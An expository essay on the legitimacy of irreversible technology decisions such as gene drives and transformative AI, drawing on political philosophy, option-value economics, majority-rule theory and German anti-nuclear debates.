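# Irreversible technology decisions and the legitimacy they require

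## What are irreversible technology decisions, and what does legitimacy mean?

An irreversible technology decision is one to use a technology whose main effects nobody can undo later, or only at prohibitive cost or delay. An example would be releasing a gene drive, a genetic element that passes to more than half of an animal's offspring and so can spread through a wild population from a small release. Suppose one country releases mosquitoes carrying a drive meant to stop malaria, and a few seasons later they turn up in a neighbouring country whose government never agreed to the release. Target Malaria, in *Regulation of transboundary movement of living modified organisms (LMOs) in the environment*, notes that officials can inspect cargo for insects but cannot stop spread by wind and flight. The first country may regret the release and repeal the law that allowed it, but Courtier-Orgogozo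 (2025), in *Risks associated with CRISPR homing gene drive*, explains that the drive would probably keep spreading even after the releases stopped. The country would still have the power to change its decision, called revisability, but no longer any power over the effects.

Four technologies already raise the question of who may decide to use them. A gene drive, which nobody has yet released into the wild, could remove or alter a species across a continent. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, chiefly with particles in the stratosphere, and would change the climate of countries that had no part in the choice. Messaging other civilizations means deliberately beaming signals towards other stars, and nobody can call a signal back. Transformative AI is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, including for the many people who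 have no influence over the companies and governments trying to build it.

### Wider authorization or expert caution

One view is that irreversible technology decisions need wider authorization than ordinary policy. Authorization is permission for a particular action, given in advance through a procedure entitled to give it. A mandate is authorization from the public, directly or through its representatives. Ordinary policy also needs a mandate, but a narrow one is tolerable because the next government can correct a mistake. When no government can correct it, the argument goes, more people should have to agree: a larger majority, several countries, or everyone whose interests the decision affects (the all-affected principle). New Zealand's Sustainability Council, for example, found that releasing gene drives against pests would need the "collective consent" of all affected countries.

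The rival answer is expert caution, in which specialists decide on restraint and impose it without a public decision. This appeals because specialists understand the hazards and most voters do not. Courtier-Orgogozo, a biologist, holds that any reasoned decision about gene drives has to rest on an assessment of benefits and risks, but she concedes that there is no standard method for weighing the two that would satisfy everyone. A biologist can explain how a drive might reach a second species, but biology can't determine how many malaria deaths the drive would have to prevent to justify taking that chance.

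The two answers can conflict. A country that loses thousands of children a year to malaria might vote for a release that most ecologists think reckless, or the public might refuse a release that specialists recommend. Holding back a release can also harm people. In *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (Think Global Health, August 2026), Fredros Okumu cited an estimate of 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024 and argued that countries should test gene drives themselves instead of dismissing them because of rumours. Nobody can undo those deaths either, so whoever imposes caution is also making an irreversible decision for other people.

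Authorization and caution can also work together. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, a study of software that makes decisions about people, use insurance as their model. Parliament and the regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, and insurers set individual premiums within those limits. Similarly, legislatures could decide whether anyone may release a gene drive and what evidence is required first, and scientists could judge whether that evidence exists. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a regulator can stop most of the harm by withdrawing an insurer's licence, whereas withdrawing permission from a team that has already released its mosquitoes achieves little. Limits on gene drives therefore have to prevent harm before release.

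A rule that requires approval from both the public and specialists also makes inaction more likely. Third World Network, a campaign group, lists the difficulty of obtaining consent from potentially affected communities among the concerns behind calls for a moratorium. In that argument, the need for authorization is a reason for caution.

### The right to decide and the belief in that right

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. People who disagree about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate usually disagree about whether it has the right to rule, which an opinion poll would not settle. Philosophers apply the term to single decisions as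 well as to institutions. For a decision about an irreversible technology, normative legitimacy is the right to make that decision for others.

The sociologist Max Weber traced belief in legitimacy to three sources: long custom, faith in a leader and trust in legality. One common defence of gene drives appeals partly to custom. GeneConvene Virtual Institute's *Is the potential for autonomous transboundary movement* responds to the charge that mosquitoes carrying a drive across borders would be something new. It cites biological control, in which people have released foreign insects against pests for more than a century, expecting them to settle over large areas regardless of borders. This precedent may make a release easier to accept, but it leaves open whether the people behind those earlier releases had the right to make them.

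Belief in an institution's legitimacy can also be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct was exposed. They add that the more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less willing people are to re-examine its legitimacy. Still, Buchanan and Keohane argue that international institutions need democratic publics to regard them as legitimate if they are to thrive. A gene drive would similarly need local communities to see it as legitimate, because every countermeasure proposed so far involves releasing more modified animals and monitoring the animal population closely, which ties those communities to the research team for years.

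A decision can be legitimate without being just or correct. Buchanan and Keohane describe legitimacy as giving people "content-independent" reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, which hold whatever people think of the particular rule. A farmer who believes that a mosquito release is a mistake has such a reason to leave the mosquitoes alone if the decision was legitimate, but not if a laboratory simply went ahead. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set the standard lower than justice because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can support together. Their account also relies on institutions revising their goals under outside criticism, which is a weaker safeguard when nobody can undo a decision's effects.

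### Where the right might come from

John Locke held that political power is legitimate only over people who have consented to it. David Hume objected that most states began in violence, without anyone's consent. Later philosophers turned to hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would give under ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) records the philosopher John Simmons's reply that hypothetical consent shows at most that a power is morally justified, and that only actual consent makes it legitimate. Actual consent has to be informed and voluntary, and it is voluntary only if there is a reasonable alternative. Someone who lives among the mosquitoes cannot opt out of them. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent suits low-stakes uses of automated decisions but fails for serious ones.

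Under procedural theories of democracy, a decision can be legitimate even when people disagree about it, provided each had an equal influence on the outcome. The philosopher David Estlund has pointed out that flipping a coin is fair too. Defenders of democracy answer that only democratic procedures publicly treat people as equals and keep some from being subordinate to the decisions of others. This is a good answer within a single state, but it counts against a state that acts alone when its decision affects its neighbours, because they had no influence on the decision, however fair the vote was at home.

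John Rawls based legitimacy on public justification, meaning that citizens may coerce one another only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. He applied this standard to basic rights and the structure of government. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it extends to detailed questions on which reasonable people differ, such as how much risk is acceptable. Most disputes about gene drives concern detailed questions of this kind.

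Finally, legitimacy might come from good results. Jeremy Bentham judged laws by their contribution to happiness. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. Arguments for deferring to cautious experts fit most naturally with this view, but Stone and Mittelstadt offer a simple counterexample. If you are an excellent investor and your friend spends impulsively, you would manage your friend's money better than your friend does, but that does not entitle you to take it over. They allow that good ends can make the use of illegitimate power permissible, as when the apartheid government of South Africa enforced its law against murder. Scientists who blocked a reckless release might likewise be right to block it without having a right to decide for everyone.

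Some philosophers defend democracy itself by its results, with the help of the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose that one of two options is correct and that each of n voters (n odd) picks it independently with probability p. The chance that the majority is correct is then

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

A majority of 101 voters is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each has a 40 per cent chance. A larger electorate therefore helps only if voters are better than chance, which is doubtful for a technology nobody has yet used.

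Political scientists group many of the same ideas into three kinds of legitimacy, which Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, applies to the European Union. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and from governments that respond to them. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work and serve the common good. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the process in between is efficient, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. In Schmidt's account, strong output can make up for weak input, and vice versa, but even an excellent process cannot make up for a lack of either. A bad process can undermine both. For example, the charges of nepotism that brought down Jacques Santer's European Commission in 1999 also obscured what the Commission had achieved.

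Irreversibility makes it riskier to let good results make up for limited input. A government that acts first and hopes the results will justify its decision is relying on an outcome it does not yet know. If voters dislike the outcome of an ordinary policy, they can remove the government and its successor can change course. With a gene drive, they can still remove the government, but its successor may be unable to undo the release. This is a reason to want more input at the start, though it does not settle how much, or from whom.

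### Consultation, consent, authorization and ratification

Four ways of involving people are easy to run together, partly because official language slides between them.

| Act | When | What happens | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Before | Decision-makers hear people's views | Nothing binding |
| Consent | Before | Each person or community agrees for itself | Blocks the action |
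| Authorization | Before | An entitled procedure permits the action on behalf of all | Blocks it if the procedure as a whole refuses; a minority cannot |
| Ratification | After | A body approves an action that someone has already taken | Assigns blame, perhaps compensation |

The difference between the first two rows has already mattered for gene drives. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene-editing, gene drives demand new regulatory approach* (2016) reports that more than 70 experts at a workshop convened by North Carolina State University generally agreed that people living where a release takes place "should be consulted" first. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that the United States has not ratified, adopted a text that, according to Courtier-Orgogozo's summary, calls for the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples and local communities.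 This is a much stricter standard, because under the workshop's wording a release could go ahead even if a village objected. In Schmidt's terms, consultation belongs to throughput, so more or better consultation would not substitute for consent.

Ratifying a decision after the fact is a respectable practice in ordinary politics, where a legislature that refuses can often restore the earlier situation. Once a gene drive has spread, refusal can't undo it. Approval at that stage is also poor evidence that people would have agreed in advance, because they readily stop questioning whatever has become part of daily life.

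### The Collingridge dilemma

If permission has to come first, someone must choose when to ask for it. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot predict its effects well, because those appear only with wide use. By the time the effects are visible, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Technology assessment, the organised study of likely effects, tries to identify them earlier, and whether it can is a question experts should approach with caution.

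Gene drives make the dilemma harder. In the laboratory, researchers have full control, and one drive wiped out caged mosquito populations within 8 to 12 generations. The same drive's effects on an ecosystem are so uncertain that Courtier-Orgogozo declined to put probabilities on the risks she reviewed. Based on models, a drive released at low frequency could reach every member of a population in about 10 to 15 generations, or roughly two years for many insects. Collingridge was describing control that is lost as a society comes to depend on a technology, but control over a gene drive could be lost before anyone depends on it.

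Every date for authorization therefore has a drawback. A public that votes before the research begins has to guess at the results, so its consent could hardly count as informed. By the time a product is ready, people know more, but developers have spent years and a great deal of money, and a refusal would disappoint patients as well as investors. The obvious compromise is to ask separately for permission to do laboratory work, run field trials and release the product fully. Waiting between these stages has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

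Staging works only if the middle stage, the field trial, can fail safely. The North Carolina workshop identified the problem in 2016: existing rules rely on containment, but a field trial would release an organism designed to spread. Remote islands provide some containment, but genetic studies show that rodents travel between islands, often by ship. A trial meant to show the public what it is agreeing to could therefore become the release itself. In that case, the public has to give permission before the trial, based on evidence from caged animals.

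## How irreversible can a technology decision be?

The harder a decision is to undo, the stronger the case for asking more people first. A field trial that turned into a release, for example, would be less alarming if the research team could remove its mosquitoes within a month. But the word "irreversible" is a poor guide to how hard a decision is to undo. Taken literally, it applies to every decision, because no one can go back in time. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a couple who holiday in Greece one July. They can go elsewhere next year, but they can't get back whatever else they might have done that July. People who call a technology irreversible usually mean, more narrowly, that it makes a large and lasting change for the worse.

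Researchers often use "irreversible" without defining it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 scientific articles and found 91 that made substantive use of "irreversible" or "reversible". Only about a quarter of those defined either word. This matters outside science because calling a change irreversible may affect how much people will pay to prevent it.

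In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgment. A physicist who calls the burning of a log irreversible is only describing it, while a doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible usually also implies that the patient has lost something valuable. Arguments about technology can easily mix description and judgment. Saying that a gene drive would persist in wild insects is a prediction, but calling that persistence a harm requires a view about what people and ecosystems stand to lose.

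### Physical limits, cost, lock-in and irreplaceable loss

The clearest cases are physical, such as the extinction of a species, which nobody can undo. Buhr and colleagues call such changes categorically irreversible. Other changes are irreversible only relative to the timescales people care about. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a political time horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. An ice sheet that took 5,000 years to grow back would be irreversibly lost on the political horizon and the 1,000-year one, but not on the 10,000-year one.

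In other cases people know how to undo an effect but cannot afford to. Sunstein notes that people can restore even lost forests, sometimes at enormous expense, and suggests that reversibility may be a continuum. Economists also use "irreversible" to describe sunk costs, which are money an investor cannot get back, such as spending on advertising or factory improvements. A sunk cost may be irreversible for a company while barely affecting anyone else, so many decisions that are irreversible in this sense need no special authorization.

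Lock-in depends more on institutions and habits than on physics, so much the same technology can be easier to abandon in one country than in another. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) compares the early history of nuclear power in India, France and the United States. In India, a three-phase plan that the physicist Homi Bhabha proposed in 1954 was still guiding policy six decades later. Official secrecy protected it from critics, and the nuclear establishment answered directly to the prime minister. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of reactors, new environmental laws helped opponents fight them in court, and expansion had stopped by the end of the 1970s. France reversed part of its choice. It kept nuclear power, but the state electricity company replaced the atomic energy commission's preferred gas-graphite reactors with pressurised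 water reactors.

Lock-in can start before a project is finished. American law requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before committing to it. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Judge Stephen Breyer thought an injunction was often appropriate when an agency had not done this properly, because officials who learn of the damage late may be held back by a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". His reasoning also applies to technologies that need public permission. A legislature that votes after a laboratory has built its breeding facilities and hired its staff can still refuse permission, but is less likely to do so.

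Finally, a loss can be irreversible because nothing could replace what is gone. Sunstein separates this idea from the economic one, in which irreversibility is a reason to pay for flexibility while knowledge improves. When people say that the extinction of an elephant species would be irreversible, they partly mean that elephants are unique and that no sum of money is equivalent to them. Sunstein denies that this makes elephants infinitely valuable, since people often trade off unlike goods. Uniqueness also doesn't settle whether to eradicate a mosquito species that spreads malaria, because each child who dies of the disease is unique too.

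### Degrees of reversibility

In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, the economist Verbruggen (2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's functional performance. His scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. Where an action falls depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what it destroys.

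Whether a thing can be substituted depends on whether people value it for itself or for what it does. If a gene drive eliminated one mosquito species, other insects might feed the same birds. Someone who cares only about the birds could then accept those insects as a substitute, but someone who cares about the species could not. Once people have decided to what extent substitutes are acceptable, Verbruggen measures an action's revocability by the cost of revoking it at a given time. Revocability concerns an action's effects, whereas revisability concerns the decision. The cost of revoking an action can rise quickly. If a gene-drive mosquito escapes its cage, a team that finds it on the first day has to search one building, but a team that finds it two years later might have to search a country.

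Few reversals are complete. In *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm compares the problem to cleaning up flour spilled on a floor, where most of it is easy to remove but the last particle is almost impossible to find. It is therefore better to judge reversibility by how much of an action's effect people can undo than by whether they can undo all of it. But the comparison doesn't hold when whatever remains can multiply. A few surviving gene-drive mosquitoes could start the spread again, and one remaining copy of an AI model's published weights is enough to make more.

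Bergen sets two conditions for a reversible technology. People must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and they must be able to undo its undesirable outcomes. A government that halts its mosquito releases meets only one of these conditions if the drive keeps spreading. He also ranks ways of undoing harm by how closely they restore the earlier state:

- Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the system recover largely by itself.
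- Reconstruction removes the source and actively rebuilds what the technology changed.
- Containment leaves the source in place but shields people from it, as with buried nuclear waste.
- Compensation pays the victims when even containment is impossible.

A developer who sets up a generous compensation fund may be treating people more fairly, but has hardly made the technology more reversible.

A technology needs some stability to work, so maximum reversibility is not a sensible goal either. A gene drive that died out after a few generations would be easier to undo, but it would probably also protect fewer people from malaria.

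Whether a decision can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it. Bergen treats reversibility as something that particular people can or cannot achieve in their circumstances, rather than a fixed property of a machine. Countering a gene drive would take further releases, so a village that regretted the first one would have to ask a laboratory to reverse it. If the laboratory refused or had closed, the release would be irreversible for the village, even though the means of reversing it existed.

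### The value of waiting

Waiting has value when it helps people avoid a mistake they could not correct. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Loggers can still cut a preserved forest next year if preservation turns out to be worth little, but nobody can bring back a felled one if preservation turns out to be worth a great deal. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice, whether to build a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

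The reasoning takes only a little algebra. Let B be the net benefit of acting, which nobody yet knows. Acting now is worth the average, E[B]. If the truth comes out after one period, waiting is worth

δ E[max(B, 0)],

where δ is a discount factor that makes later benefits count for less, and max(B, 0) means that the decision-maker goes ahead only if B is positive. Planners who overlook the chance to learn would value waiting at only δ max(E[B], 0). Option value is the difference between the two:

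OV = δ E[max(B, 0)] − δ max(E[B], 0).

Suppose that releasing a technology yields +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If planners wait and learn which outcome would occur, they will release the technology only in the good case, so with a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4. Planners who ignore this learning would value waiting at 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and so would act now. The option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 5.4 − 1.08 = 4.32.

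The planners lose slightly less than that by acting at once, 5.4 − 1.2 = 4.2, which is what the information would be worth to them. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that the two quantities are related but distinct.

Now suppose engineers develop a version that they can shut down, so that failure means a loss of 2 instead of 12. Acting now is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, almost as much as waiting. Delay and reversible design protect against the same loss, so having one makes the other less valuable.

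Companies seem to follow a similar logic. Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Climate Investment Irreversibility* that firms facing a carbon price generally increased relatively reversible investments, such as changes in the products they buy. They made more irreversible investments, such as joint ventures, where carbon pricing was more stringent or politics more stable. Option value would predict this, since a company that expects a policy to last has less to learn by waiting.

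### When delay is also irreversible

So far the only penalty for waiting is that benefits arrive later and count for a tenth less. For a disease that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, that is far too small. Those who die during another year of study will not benefit from what the study finds. If c is the expected harm during the delay, waiting is worth 5.4 − c:

| Cost of delay (c) | Wait | Act now, failure costs 12 | Act now, failure costs 2 |
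|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

With the irreversible design, acting is the better choice only if c exceeds 4.2, which is a high threshold. A release prevents the harm only if it works, which has a probability of 0.6, so the harm itself has to exceed 7 on a scale where complete success is worth 10. With the reversible design, c only has to exceed 0.2. Urgency is therefore a much better argument for a technology that people can switch off than for an irreversible one.

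In some disputes it is unclear which choice counts as waiting. Greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere, and some stay there for centuries. The judge Richard Posner has argued that cutting emissions now would give us the option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Sunstein accepts that the argument is important but replies that the cuts are irreversible too, because companies cannot recover the money they spend on cleaner equipment. A switch from coal to nuclear power could also bring irreversible harms. Some writers have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility are reasons to invest less in cutting emissions. Sunstein favours larger cuts because he judges the losses from climate change to be greater than the losses from preventing it.

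His conclusion depends on how large and how likely the losses are on each side. Irreversibility alone could not have settled the question, because both sides carried a risk of irreversible loss. Versions of the precautionary principle that single out irreversible damage have the same problem whenever every available choice risks such damage.

### Unknown odds and uninformative delays

The example also gives a probability of success, p, which may be the hardest number to find for a new technology. Acting now with the irreversible design is worth 10p − 12(1 − p), and waiting is worth 9p if delay does no harm. Acting now is better only if p is above 12/13, or about 92 per cent. Scientists who put the chance of success anywhere between 40 and 80 per cent could therefore agree to wait without settling their disagreement.

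Agreement is harder to reach when delay reduces the benefit. Suppose that waiting loses 5 whenever the release would have worked. Waiting is then worth only 4p, and acting is better if p is above two-thirds. Scientists who put p at 40 per cent would still wait, while those who put it at 80 per cent would act.

The size of the possible loss is just as uncertain. If it is 1,200 instead of 12, acting is the better choice only when success is more than 99.9 per cent certain, even if delay does no harm. An analyst can thus get almost any answer by varying a number that nobody has measured. Courtier-Orgogozo's refusal to attach probabilities to the risks of gene drives therefore looks reasonable, although without them nobody can complete the calculation for gene drives. Verbruggen finds cost-benefit analysis useful for simpler decisions but unreliable for highly complex ones, where many of the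 trade-offs are not about money.

Waiting also has to produce new information. Without it, waiting in the original example is worth only 1.08, less than the 1.2 from acting at once. The information need not be perfect. A study that is right 80 per cent of the time makes waiting worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 12), or about 3.5. A moratorium can therefore be well worth having if it includes a research programme, but it has no option value if nothing is learned in the meantime.

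Sometimes the information needed to judge an irreversible step comes only from taking it. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, showed that waiting can then lose its advantage, and used the release of genetically modified organisms as an illustration. Gene drives may be another example, since learning their effects on an ecosystem may require releasing them.

A small trial would help, provided it stayed small. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale shows after one period whether a full release would succeed or fail. The trial itself is worth 0.12, and the chance to expand it after good news is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 9 = 4.86. The total is 4.98, about four times the value of acting at full scale immediately. But this calculation is based on a loss of 1.2 if the trial fails. If the organisms spread until the loss reaches the full 12, the trial is as risky as a full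 release.

### Who holds the option

The value of keeping a decision open depends partly on whether those who decide later will use new information well, and they may not. Sunstein points out that people sometimes choose to give up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A legislature that expects lobbyists to dominate the next vote might likewise prefer to commit itself now. Le Quéré, Wilson and colleagues (2026) welcome lock-in for a similar reason. In *Irreversibility in climate action*, they argue that safeguards against backsliding have helped make key elements of climate action irreversible, and that further commitments and investments could strengthen them.

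The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. The +10 might be lives saved in one country and the −12 damage to farms and wildlife in a neighboring one. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to bear it. Genetic engineering, for instance, carries irreversible risks, but poor countries are likely to benefit most from it and so would lose most from a delay.

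Bergen acknowledges a similar gap in his two conditions, which do not specify who should fulfil them. For nuclear waste he could assume an "authorized body", but he doubts that this assumption works for technologies without central control, such as genetically modified seeds. Even if every number were correct, an economist could advise a government on when to wait, but not on whether it may impose the wait, or the risk, on its neighbours.

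## Does majority rule still bind when a decision cannot be undone?

Within a single country, the majority is usually thought entitled to impose a risk or a delay. One common reason for the minority to accept this is that it may win later votes and can then expect others to respect its decisions, as Horst Pötzsch's 2004 book *Die deutsche Demokratie* explains in a passage quoted on a worksheet from hubbs.schule. One question on the worksheet is whether a vote of 51 to 49 should settle matters of safety, freedom or a liveable environment.

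The doubt behind that question rests on an argument in four steps:

1. People who lose a vote accept the result partly because they may win a later one and reverse it.
2. Reversing a decision in this sense means changing its effects as well as the law.
3. An irreversible decision leaves the losers able to change the law but not the effects.
4. They therefore have one reason fewer to accept the result, and a bare majority has less authority than usual.

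The word "partly" in the first step limits the conclusion. Losers may also accept a result because everyone had an equal vote, or because the alternative is fighting, and both reasons still apply when the effects are permanent. If the argument is sound, a bare majority is a weaker basis for releasing a gene drive than for setting a tax rate, but it doesn't follow that the losers may ignore the vote.

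### Missiles and nuclear waste in West Germany

The political sociologist Claus Offe, a founding member of the German Green party, and his colleague Bernd Guggenberger collected essays on such doubts in *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* (Guggenberger and Offe, 1984), a book about the limits of majority democracy. At the time, peace campaigners, environmentalists and local citizens' groups were refusing to accept parliamentary votes as final. Offe thought that majority rule had to be re-examined because industrial growth was pushing ecological harm into the future (Stein, 2026, *Claus Offe (1940–2025)*). *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (Andrae, 2017) quotes his remark that nuclear waste will shape people's living conditions for millennia, like a fact of nature. Offe put military decisions in the same class.

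While NATO was planning to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in West Germany, Helmut Simon, a judge on the Federal Constitutional Court, asked at a church congress in Hanover whether a simple majority was enough for decisions that a new majority could not easily undo and that might be deadly for everyone if they were wrong. In *Herbst 83*, the philosopher Habermas (1984) quoted Simon and held that majority rule can legitimate decisions only under certain minimum conditions, including that nobody belongs to a minority by birth and that the majority takes no irreversible decisions. He also doubted that voters had endorsed the missiles, since polls suggested that the issue had not decided the March 1983 election.

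Even so, Habermas did not think that opponents could justifiably stop the deployment by force. They could break the law publicly to urge the majority to reconsider, but they owed it to the majority to remain nonviolent and accept the legal consequences.

The missile deployment turned out to be an awkward example of an irreversible decision, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap the missiles. But opponents of the deployment feared a nuclear war, which nobody could have undone.

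Nuclear power fits the argument better. In the mid-1990s, convoys began carrying spent fuel to an interim store at Gorleben in Lower Saxony. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the third convoy, in March 1997, and thirty thousand police and border guards were on duty. *Conflicting conceptualisations of 'democracy' in the German Bundestag during the anti-nuclear demonstrations* describes the debate that followed in the federal parliament. Ministers stressed that a parliamentary majority had approved the policy, and defenders of majority rule added that opponents should win their own majority if they wanted to change it. Green members replied that a legal decision could still be illegitimate. But the protesters objected to more than permanence. Many feared an "atomic state" (the title of a 1977 book by Robert Jungk), in which the government would need ever more police power to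 keep nuclear technology safe. The protests are therefore poor evidence that irreversibility alone makes people reject a vote.

The opponents eventually won. The Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998 and agreed on a phase-out, and Winter describes Germany's firm turn toward ending nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster. The last reactors closed in 2023. *Rückkehr zur Kernenergie* (2026), an article in a nuclear industry journal, now calls for a rapid return. The policy has remained revisable for decades, as the theory of majority rule requires. The early opponents stopped the reactors from producing more waste, but no majority could get rid of the waste that already existed.

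### Why losers accept defeat

Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, a study of majority voting in the European Union, asked when an outvoted minority is likely to accept a decision instead of leaving. He distinguished three dimensions of conflict:

- **Content:** acceptance is less likely when the losers care much more about the issue than the winners do.
- **Time:** it is less likely when the losers expect the decision to be irreversible.
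- **Space:** it is less likely when the losers live together in one territory.

A gene drive could cause trouble in all three dimensions. Suppose a country's urban voters approve a release in a rural province whose inhabitants oppose it. The inhabitants would live among the mosquitoes, could not get rid of them later, and could easily organise as a region. Gorleben had some of the same features. However, Vobruba does not test these hypotheses, and they concern legitimacy only in the sociological sense.

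Andrae argues on normative grounds that majority rule requires decisions to be revisable, since the principle can hold over time only if a minority that becomes the majority can change what the old majority decided. He cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's dictum that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively", and points out that this is meaningful only if both the decision and its consequences can be changed. He also draws on the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey, who saw inquiry as a process of trial and correction, to argue that political decisions tend to be better when their consequences have to be reversible.

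A government that expects to lose the next election may choose an irreversible option because its successor will be unable to undo it. Andrae cites a 1989 economic analysis of how governments restrict their successors, which gave Margaret Thatcher's reforms and the settlement policy of Israel's Likud governments as examples. Under a bare-majority rule, a party with a temporary lead could do this on any subject. This seems a stronger reason for concern than the losers' disappointment, because governments would have a motive to choose permanent measures even when reversible ones would work as well.

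Defenders of procedural theories of democracy find it hard to explain why voters may not elect a dictator. Charles (2013), in *The Proceduralist Case for Judicial Review*, answers that a majority needs a greater justification for giving up future power than for an ordinary decision. To meet that standard, it must give up only questions that something other than a majority vote can properly settle, and the new procedure must be fair and suited to those questions. Charles argues that a court with the final say on constitutional rights can meet these conditions, whereas a dictator meets none of them.

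An irreversible technology decision also takes a question away from later majorities, but it gives no one else the power to decide it. Once a gene drive has spread, no court or ruler decides whether the mosquitoes should carry it, so there is no new procedure to check for fairness. One could reply that the voters have closed only one question and kept their power over everything else, as they do when they approve felling an old forest. That reply is fair for a drive in one minor pest, but much less convincing for transformative AI, which could affect many of the questions that later majorities would want to decide.

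### Supermajorities and the status quo

If a bare majority is not enough for an irreversible decision, the obvious remedy is to require a larger one. Vobruba recommends qualified majorities for basic questions of European integration. Requiring a larger majority leaves fewer people on the losing side and makes it harder for a party with a narrow lead to bind its successors, though the losers still have no chance to reverse the decision.

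Suppose a country requires a two-thirds majority to release a gene drive against malaria, and only 60 per cent vote in favour. They would be in much the same position as the losers of any ordinary vote if they could try again next year and little happened in between. But people will die of malaria during that year, and for those people the decision not to release the gene drive is irreversible. The 40 per cent who voted against the release have then made an irreversible choice for everyone, although the rule would not have let even 65 per cent make the opposite choice.

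Requiring two-thirds for both options still favours refraining, because with a vote of 60 to 40 neither side would reach the threshold and the country would refrain by default. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, simple majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Any supermajority rule that always gives a result and treats voters alike must therefore favour one of the options. Defenders of such a rule need to show that the favoured option deserves the advantage. With irreversible technology, their best reason is that refraining usually leaves more choices open. Where refraining does not do so, they have little reason to require more than a simple majority.

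One might also defend a high threshold as a guard against error, but the Condorcet jury theorem gives this less support than one might expect. Take again 101 voters who each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and suppose that acting and refraining are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. If acting leads by m votes, the odds that acting is right are

(0.6 / 0.4)^m = 1.5^m.

If acting wrongly is L times as bad as refraining wrongly, the group should act only when 1.5^m is greater than L, where m is the lead in votes for acting. With 101 voters and L = 10, a lead of 7 is enough, or 54 votes to 47. Even for L = 1,000, the group needs a lead of only 19, or 60 votes to 41, while a two-thirds rule would require 68 votes.

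With a million such voters, a lead of about 20 would still be enough. The theorem gives this absurd result because it assumes that voters judge independently. Real voters rely on the same few studies and news reports, and if those are wrong, two-thirds of the voters may be wrong together. A supermajority rule is therefore easier to defend as fair to the losers than as a way of finding the right answer.

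### Repeated votes, referendums and delay

Offe suggested moratoria and compulsory repetition of decisions, so that people would have to consider the distant effects of what they do. How well repetition works depends on which result has to be repeated. Vobruba observed that European integration treated a "no" as reversible and a "yes" as final. Irish voters, for example, rejected the Treaty of Nice in 2001 and approved it in 2002. If a proposal has a 30 per cent chance of passing each time, independently, and its supporters get three attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If it has to pass three times in a row, the chance is 0.3³, or less than 3 per cent. Successive votes are never fully independent, but repeating a vote after a "no" still makes approval more likely, and repeating it after a "yes" makes approval less likely. Irreversible decisions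 should therefore require repeated approval.

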